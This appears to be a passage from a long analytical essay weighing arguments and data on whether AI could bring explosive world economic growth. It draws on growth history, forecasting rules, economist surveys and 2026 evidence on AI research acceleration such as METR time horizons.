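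MacAskill's prior treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity spreads through the galaxy and a trillion trillion people follow us, the chance is one in a million trillion. Raising one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if we are that influential as if we are not. He estimates that this ratio is about three for a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

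Improbability alone is no reason to doubt something, since any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely unlikely. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the most influential time is suspicious in the same way, because biased reasoning would so easily produce it. He quotes Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, who urged his master to conquer the rival states, saying, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." MacAskill also argues that influence has risen over the centuries along with scientific and moral knowledge. If it keeps rising, people after us will be more influential than we are.

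Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the claim MacAskill tests assumes an enormous future. Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it. If the size of the future is uncertain, the prior has to average over the possibilities, and the chance of a small future raises that average a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are the last, one person in 7,700 belongs to the most influential million. The prior is then at least a tenth of that, or one in 77,000, even if the remaining 90% goes to a future with a trillion trillion people. This is still low, but it is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's smallest figure.

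Mogensen also finds a tension between MacAskill's two arguments. If influence has always been rising, we are more influential than everyone before us, which is the kind of claim the random-draw argument makes improbable.

MacAskill's prior applies to explosive growth only if such growth would also permanently fix the course of the future. GWP could grow by 30% a year in this century without making it the most influential century ever, just as the Industrial Revolution transformed the economy without settling everything that came after. Some forecasters do expect explosive growth to have that permanent effect. Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another, so he has to answer MacAskill's argument.

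Karnofsky first narrows the comparison. Humans have existed for somewhere between 500 and 50,000 centuries, but for most of that time there were few people and hardly any lasting technological progress. He instead supposes a 10% chance that humanity will found a stable, galaxy-wide civilization within the next 10,000 years, which gives each of those hundred centuries about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one in which it happens. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate, and tries to close the gap with other signs that the present is unusual, including how recently AI research began and how fast the economy is growing.

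He also disputes the claim that AI researchers have spent decades predicting imminent human-level AI. According to a history he cites, the greatest hype came between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. One clear period of excessive optimism is a reason for caution, but not for dismissing every later forecast.

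### Why present growth cannot last

MacAskill acknowledges that today's fast growth is also the strongest argument against his conclusion. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* argues that such growth can't continue, using a calculation it credits to the blog Overcoming Bias. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. At the current 3%, the economy would reach that size in about 5,500 years.

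Some readers objected that quality of life could keep improving without more material. Karnofsky responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already granted that such an economy is imaginable, but it would require a more radical transformation than anything in history so far, so it is odd to assume it as part of business as usual. Other readers said the question could wait a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky replies that he tries to picture an observer billions of years old, to whom the present rate of growth would seem to have only just begun.

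Karnofsky lists three ways the present era could end: growth could fade, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could speed up until it reached physical limits. Even doubling every year could continue for only about 250 years before the economy ran out of atoms. This calculation gives no reason to expect one of these endings over the others. In *The future of growth*, Vinding uses Hanson's version of the same limit to argue that growth will fall to nearly zero.

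The calculation is also weak evidence about this century. If 2% growth is equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance that it ends in a particular one is just over 1%, and only part of that is the chance of an explosion. MacAskill similarly objects that rapid growth makes the next few thousand years unusual, but not the next hundred in particular. The argument is much stronger against the belief that growth of a few percent is the economy's natural state. Such growth looks permanent on a chart that begins in 1950, but on one that begins in 5000 BCE it appears as a nearly vertical line at the very end.

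### How cautious is a forecast of steady growth?

By Roodman's estimates of GWP, average growth roughly doubled or more in each of the eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A forecast at the start of each century that growth would stay the same would have been too low every time. This record doesn't fully support people who expect the future to resemble recent decades, who often treat their view as the cautious assumption and leave the burden of proof entirely with the other side.

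The opposite rule, that growth will keep accelerating, has failed more recently. Someone who followed it in 1970 would have been wrong for more than half a century. Even the earlier accelerations were slower than a shift to explosive growth by 2100 would be. The growth rate took about five centuries to rise from 0.3% to 3%, and it would now have to rise tenfold again in less than 75 years.

How much evidence a forecast needs therefore depends on the period it covers. Karnofsky accepted that recent stagnation in the richest economies is a good reason to be skeptical of transformative AI by 2036, but still gave it more than a 10% chance. Over a few years, steady growth is the safer forecast, because world growth has rarely changed much in so short a time. A forecast that growth will stay near 3% for another two centuries is a much stronger claim, because it has to hold for about as long as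 modern growth has existed.

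## How can growth history be turned into a probability?

A forecast of steady growth becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends. The simplest estimate of how quickly this happens uses only how long the current growth pattern has lasted.

### The age of steady growth

Suppose someone comes across a pattern at a random moment in its life and knows only that it has lasted T years. There is an even chance that they have arrived in the first half of its life, in which case it will last at least another T years. More generally, the pattern ends within the next t years only if more than T/(T + t) of its life has already passed. The chance of arriving that late is

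t / (T + t)

The table applies this rule to steady growth, starting from 2026.

| What counts as the pattern | Years so far | Chance of ending by 2050 | Chance of ending by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth in American income per person | 150 | 14% | 33% |
| Steady growth in the richest countries, counted from 1900 | 126 | 16% | 37% |
| World growth without acceleration, counted from 1960 | 66 | 27% | 53% |

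These are chances of a change in either direction, and slower population growth is a reason to expect growth to fall. If, for illustration, half of all changes were increases and a quarter of those increases took growth above 30%, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 would be between 4% and 7%. These two invented fractions cut the estimate by a factor of eight, while the choice of starting date changes it by less than a factor of two.

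Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applies the same rule to AI under the name Lindy's Law. His target is the slogan that all exponential curves eventually flatten into an S-shape. He agrees that they do, but not necessarily at the moment when somebody is drawing the graph. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor should not expect an eruption within the hour, but if it says ten minutes ago, they should. Dating the current run of AI progress from 2019, Alexander expects about seven more years of it and gives a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), that it ends within two. (He calls the seven years an average. It is really the median, since under this formula the average is infinite.)

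Alexander's main example of the opposite mistake is a forecast from early 2026. A team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to measurements of AI capabilities by METR, which tests AI systems, and predicted that progress would level off. The next model released exceeded the prediction. Alexander also cites the United Nations' repeated forecasts that falling birth rates were about to stabilize, and years of forecasts that the growth of solar power would stall. He chose these cases because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts succeed. The airspeed record, which he also discusses, did flatten, at about 3,500 kilometers per hour.

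Alexander recommends the rule only for people who know almost nothing about the process. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it should use that knowledge to forecast an epidemic. Economists know less about growth than doctors know about epidemics, but they have a plausible explanation for the past century's steady growth, which depends on a growing population of researchers. The rule also assumes that the question is asked at a random moment. That is doubtful, because people are asking it largely in response to AI, which looks capable of ending steady growth.

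The rule can also contradict itself when one trend affects another. Suppose that ten more years of rapid AI progress would be enough to end steady growth by 2036. The rule gives AI progress a 7/17, or 41%, chance of lasting that long, so steady growth should have at least a 41% chance of ending by then. But the rule gives only a 10/160, or 6%, chance of that when applied directly to 150 years of steady growth.

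By 1700, farming had dominated the world economy for about 6,400 years on Hanson's dating. Applied then, shortly before the Industrial Revolution, the rule would have given farming's slow growth a 1.5% chance of ending within a century. An event with that probability should happen about once in 65 tries, so one such miss doesn't refute the rule. But the rule gives a pattern a lower chance of ending within the next century the longer it has lasted, so its estimate is always lowest just before the pattern ends.

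### Years or doublings

Garfinkel suggests another simple estimate in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* If the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, the chance that it will jump at least once more should be above 50%. He sets no deadline for the next jump. To add one, a forecaster must decide how to measure the time between jumps.

If the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution count as the two jumps, there has been one every 6,000 years on average since 10,000 BCE. At that rate, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1.2%. But if we count doublings of output instead of years, the two jumps occurred within 15.5 doublings, a rate of 13% per doubling. If growth stays near 3% a year, the economy will double about three more times by 2100, and the chance of another jump is 34%.

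Christiano prefers to count doublings. He thinks acceleration happens somewhat randomly, on a timescale that depends on the current growth rate, so a forecaster should give it a significant chance during each doubling. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Garfinkel's regressions gave every year in history the same weight. The next table shows how differently doublings and years divide up the past. It uses Hanson's figure of 10,000 people two million years ago, assumes they lived at subsistence, and takes later output from Roodman.

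| Period | Years | Doublings of output | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million BCE to 10,000 BCE | 1,990,000 | 8.6 | 36% |
| 10,000 BCE to 1500 | 11,500 | 7.4 | 31% |
| 1500 to 1960 | 460 | 5.0 | 21% |
| 1960 to 2019 | 59 | 3.1 | 13% |

Counting doublings of output, rather than calendar years, makes the estimate less sensitive to where history starts. Moving the start back to two million years ago lowers the chance of another jump by 2100 from 34% to 23%, while the estimate based on calendar years falls from 1.2% to less than 0.01%. Counting doublings also reflects the reasonable expectation that more should happen in sixty years with billions of people than in sixty years with a few thousand. But if growth accelerated because higher output supported more inventors, a doubling of output has no special importance once higher output stops doing so.

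Measuring time in economic doublings, as Christiano does, favors acceleration in some respects, but it also makes recent slow growth count more heavily against it. How heavily depends on whether the forecaster is counting historic jumps or ordinary speed-ups. If each doubling has a 13% chance of bringing a historic jump, there is a 66% chance of seeing none in three doublings. Ordinary speed-ups used to be much more common. In Christiano's list of doublings from the year 0 to 1975, six of the seven comparisons between one doubling and the next show a shorter time. At that rate, there would be only about a 2% chance of two doublings in a row failing to be faster than the one before, which has now happened. The 2% is too low, because slow doublings tend to come together, and Christiano accepts that decades of stagnation should raise the probability of more stagnation. Even so, the recent past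 is much stronger evidence against a smoothly accelerating curve than against rare jumps.

Davidson built a forecasting model on this clock, which is the source of his correction to Roodman's dates. He divided history into periods in which GWP rose by 60%, calculated how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next, and forecast growth by drawing at random from those changes. Each draw multiplies the latest growth rate, so one slow period lowers every later forecast. He also gave older data less weight, so an observation from 1820 counts about half as much as one from 2000. The model gives explosive growth a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2093 and 70% by 2200, and a 15% chance of never happening.

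These dates are sensitive to how much growth accelerates and how heavily old data is weighted. By Davidson's figures, the growth rate has risen by an average of about 40% each time GWP doubled. In a calculation without random draws, if growth starts at 3% in 2026 and rises by 40% after every doubling, it passes 30% in about 2102. If it rises by 20% instead, it passes 30% in about 2156. Giving data from 1820 a quarter of the weight of data from 2000, instead of half, would delay Davidson's median date by another 36 years, though he considers that too steep a discount. His model also doesn't account for the end of the link between output and population, so it still draws on accelerations from a time when more output meant more people.

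### Simple curves and detailed histories

Forecasters can also assign a probability to each account of the past and update those probabilities on the data. Their starting probabilities must balance simplicity against historical detail.

Christiano argues for favoring the simpler model. A staircase of three exponentials has more adjustable numbers than a single hyperbolic curve, so some version of it will fit almost anything. Suppose the curve has one adjustable number, the staircase has three, and each number can take ten values. If the two models start with equal probability, each of the curve's ten versions has a starting probability of 5%, and each of the staircase's thousand versions has 0.05%. If only one version of each model comes close to the data, the data must be a hundred times more probable under the staircase's version than under the curve's for the two models to end up equally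 probable.

This penalty is smaller when fewer values were plausible beforehand. Someone who already knows from archaeology roughly when farming began does not have to spread the probability for the date of the first step over two million years. One participant in the discussion found the argument from extra numbers only mildly compelling, because they thought evidence about similar systems should easily outweigh it.

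Garfinkel starts from the differences between eras. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and a waterwheel could power only what stood next to it. Goods and news moved no faster than wind and animals could carry them. Hardly anyone could read, many modern financial and legal institutions did not exist, and organized research played almost no part in growth. Garfinkel would be surprised if one equation with a few fixed numbers described growth across all these eras well. He thinks this evidence, together with the large differences in growth between modern countries, counts at least as much as a model's simplicity.

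Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a jump harder to explain, since something must have made them all change together. If they had changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel answered that historians can observe that the changes happened within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that some of them probably caused others. This seems right, but it means the jump lasted a few centuries, and a jump that long is hard to tell apart from a steep part of a curve.

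Garfinkel also distrusts forecasts made by fitting such curves. When a quantity's growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola will often be the simplest formula that fits, but he expects its forecasts to fail more often than not, because he thinks a one-time change usually explains the rise. He offers this as a general impression, and it would be a good argument if someone had counted the cases.

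An invented example shows what recent growth does to the balance. Give the hyperbolic curve a 40% weight at the start, and the other accounts 60% between them. Suppose that growth as slow as that since 1960 had a probability of 0.1 if the curve were right and 0.5 if it were not. The curve's weight then becomes

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.04/0.34, or about 12%.

All the inputs in the next table are equally illustrative.

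| Starting weight on the curve | Probability of slow growth if the curve is right | Probability if it is wrong | Final weight on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 23% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 18% |

The answer depends heavily on the probability of slow growth under the curve, which is also the hardest input to estimate. The random shocks in Roodman's model are large enough to make a few slow decades fairly ordinary, but the count of doublings above would put that probability nearer 0.02. The probability of slow growth under the other accounts should not be close to 1, because Hanson's staircase also predicts faster growth than the world has had.

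If explosive growth by 2100 is certain on the curve and has a 5% chance otherwise, updating these weights lowers its probability from 43% to 16%. But this update concerns only whether the old curve still holds, and someone can be sure that it doesn't while still expecting AI to start a similar one.

Christiano claims little more for his own extrapolations. In the discussion, he summed them up as "maybe, maybe not" and said that they mainly stop him from assuming the future will resemble the recent past. He then looks at what is happening in technology.

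### A forecast that depends on AI workers

If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra researchers, the slowdown since 1960 is weak evidence about a world with AI workers. Splitting the curve's 40% into two hypotheses, again with invented numbers, shows how much this changes the update.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of slow growth since 1960 | Weight after |
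|---|---|---|---|
| Growth accelerates whatever happens to population | 10% | 0.1 | 2% |
| Growth accelerates only while output multiplies researchers | 30% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Past increases came from one-off changes | 60% | 0.5 | 65% |

The slowdown nearly eliminates the unconditional curve but leaves the feedback hypothesis slightly more probable than before. The 0.5 in the feedback hypothesis's row may be too high, because the hypothesis also needs ideas to have become harder to find at about the right pace, and because economists worked out much of this explanation after seeing the slowdown. With 0.25 instead, the hypothesis ends at 19%. The slowdown then counts substantially against it, but still far less than against the unconditional curve.

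A forecaster who takes this route can split the question:

P(explosive) = P(AI workers) × P(explosive, given AI workers) + P(no AI workers) × P(explosive, given none)

Davidson used this structure in 2021. He put the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2080 at about 45%, choosing that date so that growth would have time to respond. Sufficiently capable AI meant a "virtual worker" able to do anything a top human employee could do remotely. The 45% is a weighted average of three estimates. He gave 70% of the weight to a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra of when the necessary computing would become affordable, which he read as giving about 50%. He split the rest equally between surveys of AI researchers, which gave 45%, and his own study of how long comparable technologies had taken to develop, which gave 15%.

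For explosive growth once such AI exists, he reached 60% in two steps. He gave an 80% chance that AI able to replace workers would tend to produce explosive growth, mainly because he put 80% of his weight on theories in which growth comes from ideas. He then allowed a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, on what he describes as very little research. For explosive growth without such AI, he allowed 2%. The total is

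0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 = 0.28

which he rounds to 30%. He gives about 8% to a smaller rise, with growth in world output per person above 5% for more than twenty years, 25% to growth near its recent rate, and 40% to growth below 1.5%. (Because of rounding, the figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) On another day, he writes, his figure for explosive growth might have been 15% or 60%. He is confident only that it should exceed 10%, which follows from a better than 30% chance of the AI and a better than one-in-three chance of explosive growth once it exists.

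The next table keeps his 2% and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance of AI workers in time | Explosive growth if the chance given AI workers is 5% | If it is 33% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 11% | 19% |
| 45% | 3% | 16% | 28% |
| 80% | 4% | 27% | 48% |

A forecaster who now thinks AI workers are more likely than Davidson did in 2021 should use a row further down the table. How much this changes the forecast depends on the column. In the left-hand column, explosive growth remains improbable even if AI workers are nearly certain.

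The method's weakness is that nobody has observed an economy with AI workers, so forecasters have to estimate the chance of explosive growth in one from models and arguments about bottlenecks. Growth history only helps them decide which kind of model to trust. Breaking a forecast into parts can also change the result. Davidson would have put the chance of explosive growth given AI at about 75%, instead of 60%, if he had estimated it directly. "AI workers" also has to mean the same thing in both parts of the calculation. A forecaster who imagines office software when judging whether AI will arrive, but cheap, capable robots when judging its effects, will get too high a total.

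### Ignorance and extreme outcomes

Davidson argues that even people who trust none of these models shouldn't rule out explosive growth. If nobody understands why growth rose so much over ten thousand years, or why it has been steady for the past 150, nobody can say that it won't rise again. Someone who thinks growth rose in a few historical jumps would have to explain why there won't be another. Being unable to imagine the next jump isn't enough, since people in 1600 could not have imagined industrial machinery.

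This is a good argument against a probability near zero, but it doesn't support any other particular number. The same ignorance would make it wrong to rule out a long decline. The argument also has little effect on Davidson's estimate, because the 2% he assigns to explosive growth without advanced AI adds only about one percentage point to the total. He says that 5% or 10% would also be reasonable there, which would add three to five points. Nearly all of his 30% comes from a specific theory about what AI workers would do.

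Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that the accelerations are over. But in his model of random hyperbolic growth, expected future output is infinite. He writes that giving this model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast of stagnation makes overall expected output infinite too.

A finite version shows how this works. Suppose there is a 99% chance that growth stays at 3%, which would make output about nine times as large by 2100, and a 1% chance that output grows ten-thousand-fold. The expected multiple is then

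0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 109

and the improbable outcome supplies more than 90% of it. Explosive growth is no more likely than before, at 1%, and the median forecast is still a ninefold rise. The expectation depends almost entirely on how large the extreme outcome can be. If physical limits stopped output at a thousand times its present level, the expected multiple would fall to 19, and at a hundred times it would be about 10. Roodman's point is a good reason for planners to take small probabilities of enormous growth seriously. It cannot show how large those probabilities are, and a ten-thousandfold rise in output would not make people's lives ten thousand times better.

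### What economists and forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed several groups between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with records of unusually accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. They all forecast American economic growth, first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, the superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

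| Group | Expected annual growth, 2045–2049 | Expected growth given rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile given rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

None of these groups expects anything close to 30%. The rapid scenario resembles a world with AI workers, and the typical economist gives less than a 10% chance that growth under it would exceed 7% two decades later. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth in a similar world at 60%, and Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about even. The economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips.

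So the two sides would disagree even if they shared a view of how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found the same among the economists. Disagreement about AI's economic effects in a given scenario accounted for about 16% of the variation in their growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty. The split between the two kinds of disagreement is imprecise, because two people assuming rapid progress may have imagined quite different AI systems.

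The survey is weaker evidence about explosive growth than it appears in the table. It covered the United States up to 2050, whereas Davidson's forecast covers the world up to 2100. Respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so someone who thought explosive growth had a 5% chance could have given the same answers as someone who thought it had none. The same limitation applies to an older survey that Davidson discusses, in which no economist's 90th percentile for growth in world output per person up to 2100 exceeded 6%. Some of the AI experts in the newer survey did forecast growth well above 10%. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. If so, some of the forecasts restate the record of recent decades rather than add an independent judgment.

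Economists' doubts about adoption still deserve weight, because economists study how technologies spread and progress in AI research doesn't directly address those doubts. A forecaster who accepts them, and gives explosive growth a 5% chance even with AI workers, would put its overall chance by 2100 at 3% or 4%. Doubling the chance that AI workers arrive in time would barely change that figure.

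## Is the feedback from output to research visible yet?

AI companies already run a small version of the ideas feedback loop by using AI systems for research, selling the results and buying more computing. For this to change world growth, spending has to buy more AI work, that work has to speed up research, the research has to raise output, and the extra output has to pay for more AI. The first two steps are now visible inside the companies, though how much AI speeds up research is uncertain. The effect on world output is not yet visible.

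### What spending buys

In late March 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $14 worth of AI a day. By mid-August the median had passed $600, and the top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000, according to the investor Tunguz. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts the median at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports usage of up to $23,000 a day among the heaviest users.

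The median therefore rose about 170-fold in about seven months. If hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by less than a fifth over that period, so nearly all of the rise must have come from researchers using AI more. The rise can't continue at that pace, because a company can move computing from other uses to its researchers only until they have all of it. After that, more AI work requires more chips or more efficient software.

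These are also list prices, which OpenAI does not have to pay for its own systems, and they measure how much researchers use AI, not what that use achieves. Working time also measures use rather than results. Tunguz reports that in August OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) logged 3.14 eight-hour workdays for every human one. He asks whether this threefold gain comes only from machines working 24 hours a day while people work eight. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

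### How much research AI can do

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects it to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, not how long it can work. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

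GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. They needed new, longer tasks to measure this, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took a person eight hours or more, and METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

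An AI with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every 27-hour job, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand, like a newly hired contractor, and someone who already knows it might finish much sooner. Agents also do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

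The November update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI systems have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and developers can use the result to train the next system. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress in other abilities might not have. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can do difficult research, but weaker evidence about fields such as drug development, where checking an idea can take years.

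OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers actually gave to agents. In October, agents finished without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. High-level planning was a small part of what the agents did.

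Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's tests. He estimates from METR's trend that the best systems in September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the length he derives from OpenAI's own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length he derives from Google's (about 9 minutes).

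Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. If a quarter of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or badly described, no system can complete 80% of them, whatever their length. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. But OpenAI's 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of only two or three hours on real research, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. This second gap doesn't depend on the 80% threshold, and it is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a direct measure of how much research AI can take over.

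### From finished tasks to faster research

Agents can finish many tasks without making research much faster, because the remaining tasks may take as long as before. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that its researchers were producing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

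In July, METR (2026) described how hard it is to measure the overall effect. Few tests of AI research record how well people do in the same time, and many use textbook problems. An agent might solve textbook problems easily and still fail to improve algorithms that experts have spent years refining.

METR later studied the question inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that the company's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. The evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is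 hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative.

The scores of public models alone could be interpreted less dramatically, as one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. All of these interpretations are consistent with a single move from one steady rate of progress to a faster one. A self-sustaining acceleration would need the rate to keep rising as each generation of AI improved the next, and the series is too short to show that.

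In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates three effects that such an acceleration needs. Better AI has to supply more research labor, that labor has to add to total research effort, and that effort has to produce still better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first has become much stronger, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large increase in useful labor.

The second effect depends on computing, because researchers need it to run experiments. Davidson notes that progress has roughly doubled in speed even though computing has not grown any faster. If computing were already a strict limit, the extra labor would have achieved very little. Computing could still become a limit later. He sees only slight new evidence on the third effect. Some of the recent speed-up may have come from unusually easy discoveries, such as new ways of training models by trial and error.

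Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but that progress might or might not keep accelerating afterward. Even without further acceleration, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### From research to world output

World output still grows by about 3% a year, and income per person in the United States has not clearly left its long-run path of about 2%. So there is no sign yet of feedback strong enough to change the growth of whole economies. Weak links, the tasks that still hold back production, could explain this.

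The AI industry may also be too small to noticeably affect world output, which is roughly $110 trillion a year at current prices. Suppose an industry sells $100 billion worth of AI services, about 0.1% of that, and its sales rise eightfold in a year. It would add at most 0.6 percentage points to world growth, well within the usual variation. If sales rose eightfold again the next year, they would add about 5 points, enough to stand out clearly from that variation.

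Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence against an acceleration in the next decade, but much better evidence that a large one has not already begun. The calculation probably overstates the effect on output, because a customer who pays for AI may stop paying someone else for the same work. But competition may keep the price of AI services well below their value to customers, which would push the estimate the other way.

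### From output back to AI

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that sales by the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. He notes that higher revenue pays for more computing, which helps produce better systems and more revenue.

Much of the rise in the growth rate has a simpler explanation than feedback. Todd observes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in their combined revenue sped up as Anthropic's share increased. For example, if a company with 90% of sales grows 3.5-fold every year and one with 10% grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

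Revenue also shows only that customers are willing to pay, and at first they can take the money from other parts of their budgets. For the loop to run through the whole economy, AI has to raise what those customers produce so that they can afford more AI. Investors can pay for computing in the meantime, as they did when Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, but they would stop if they came to doubt that AI would raise output.

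### Is AI capability growing hyperbolically?

METR's original study found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months. If growth is hyperbolic, with a doubling time of seven months at a four-minute horizon and 3.6 months at a 27-hour horizon, B is about 0.11. The horizon would then become infinite in late 2030, in a little under four years.

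Two doubling times are enough to calculate B but not to test whether the curve is right. Horizons could also have grown exponentially at one rate and then at a faster one, perhaps starting when companies began training models to reason at length. The table continues both patterns from a horizon of 27 hours. The middle row shows what happens if the doubling time is 10% shorter than METR estimates.

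| Pattern | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Doubling every 3.24 months | 350 hours | 4,600 hours |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.11 | 390 hours | 17,500 hours |

After a year, the hyperbola would be hard to tell from an exponential with a slightly shorter doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human timings changed doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Differences between the people METR timed could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

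An error that affected every horizon equally would not change the shape of the trend. But if the people METR used for its hardest tasks were more skilled, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older models. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. After two years, the hyperbola in the table would be easier to recognize, provided METR could still find people to complete tasks that take more than a year of full-time work.

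Researchers have fitted several curves to the earlier data. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential clearly fit best. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the failed Wharton forecast in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by fitting an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on June 6, 2025.

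Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the horizons rather than in their logarithms, so the few models with the longest horizons dominated the comparison. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms, which give a twofold error the same weight at two minutes as at two hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous and that data alone could not rule out either shape, but horizons have since risen far above their simple S-curve.

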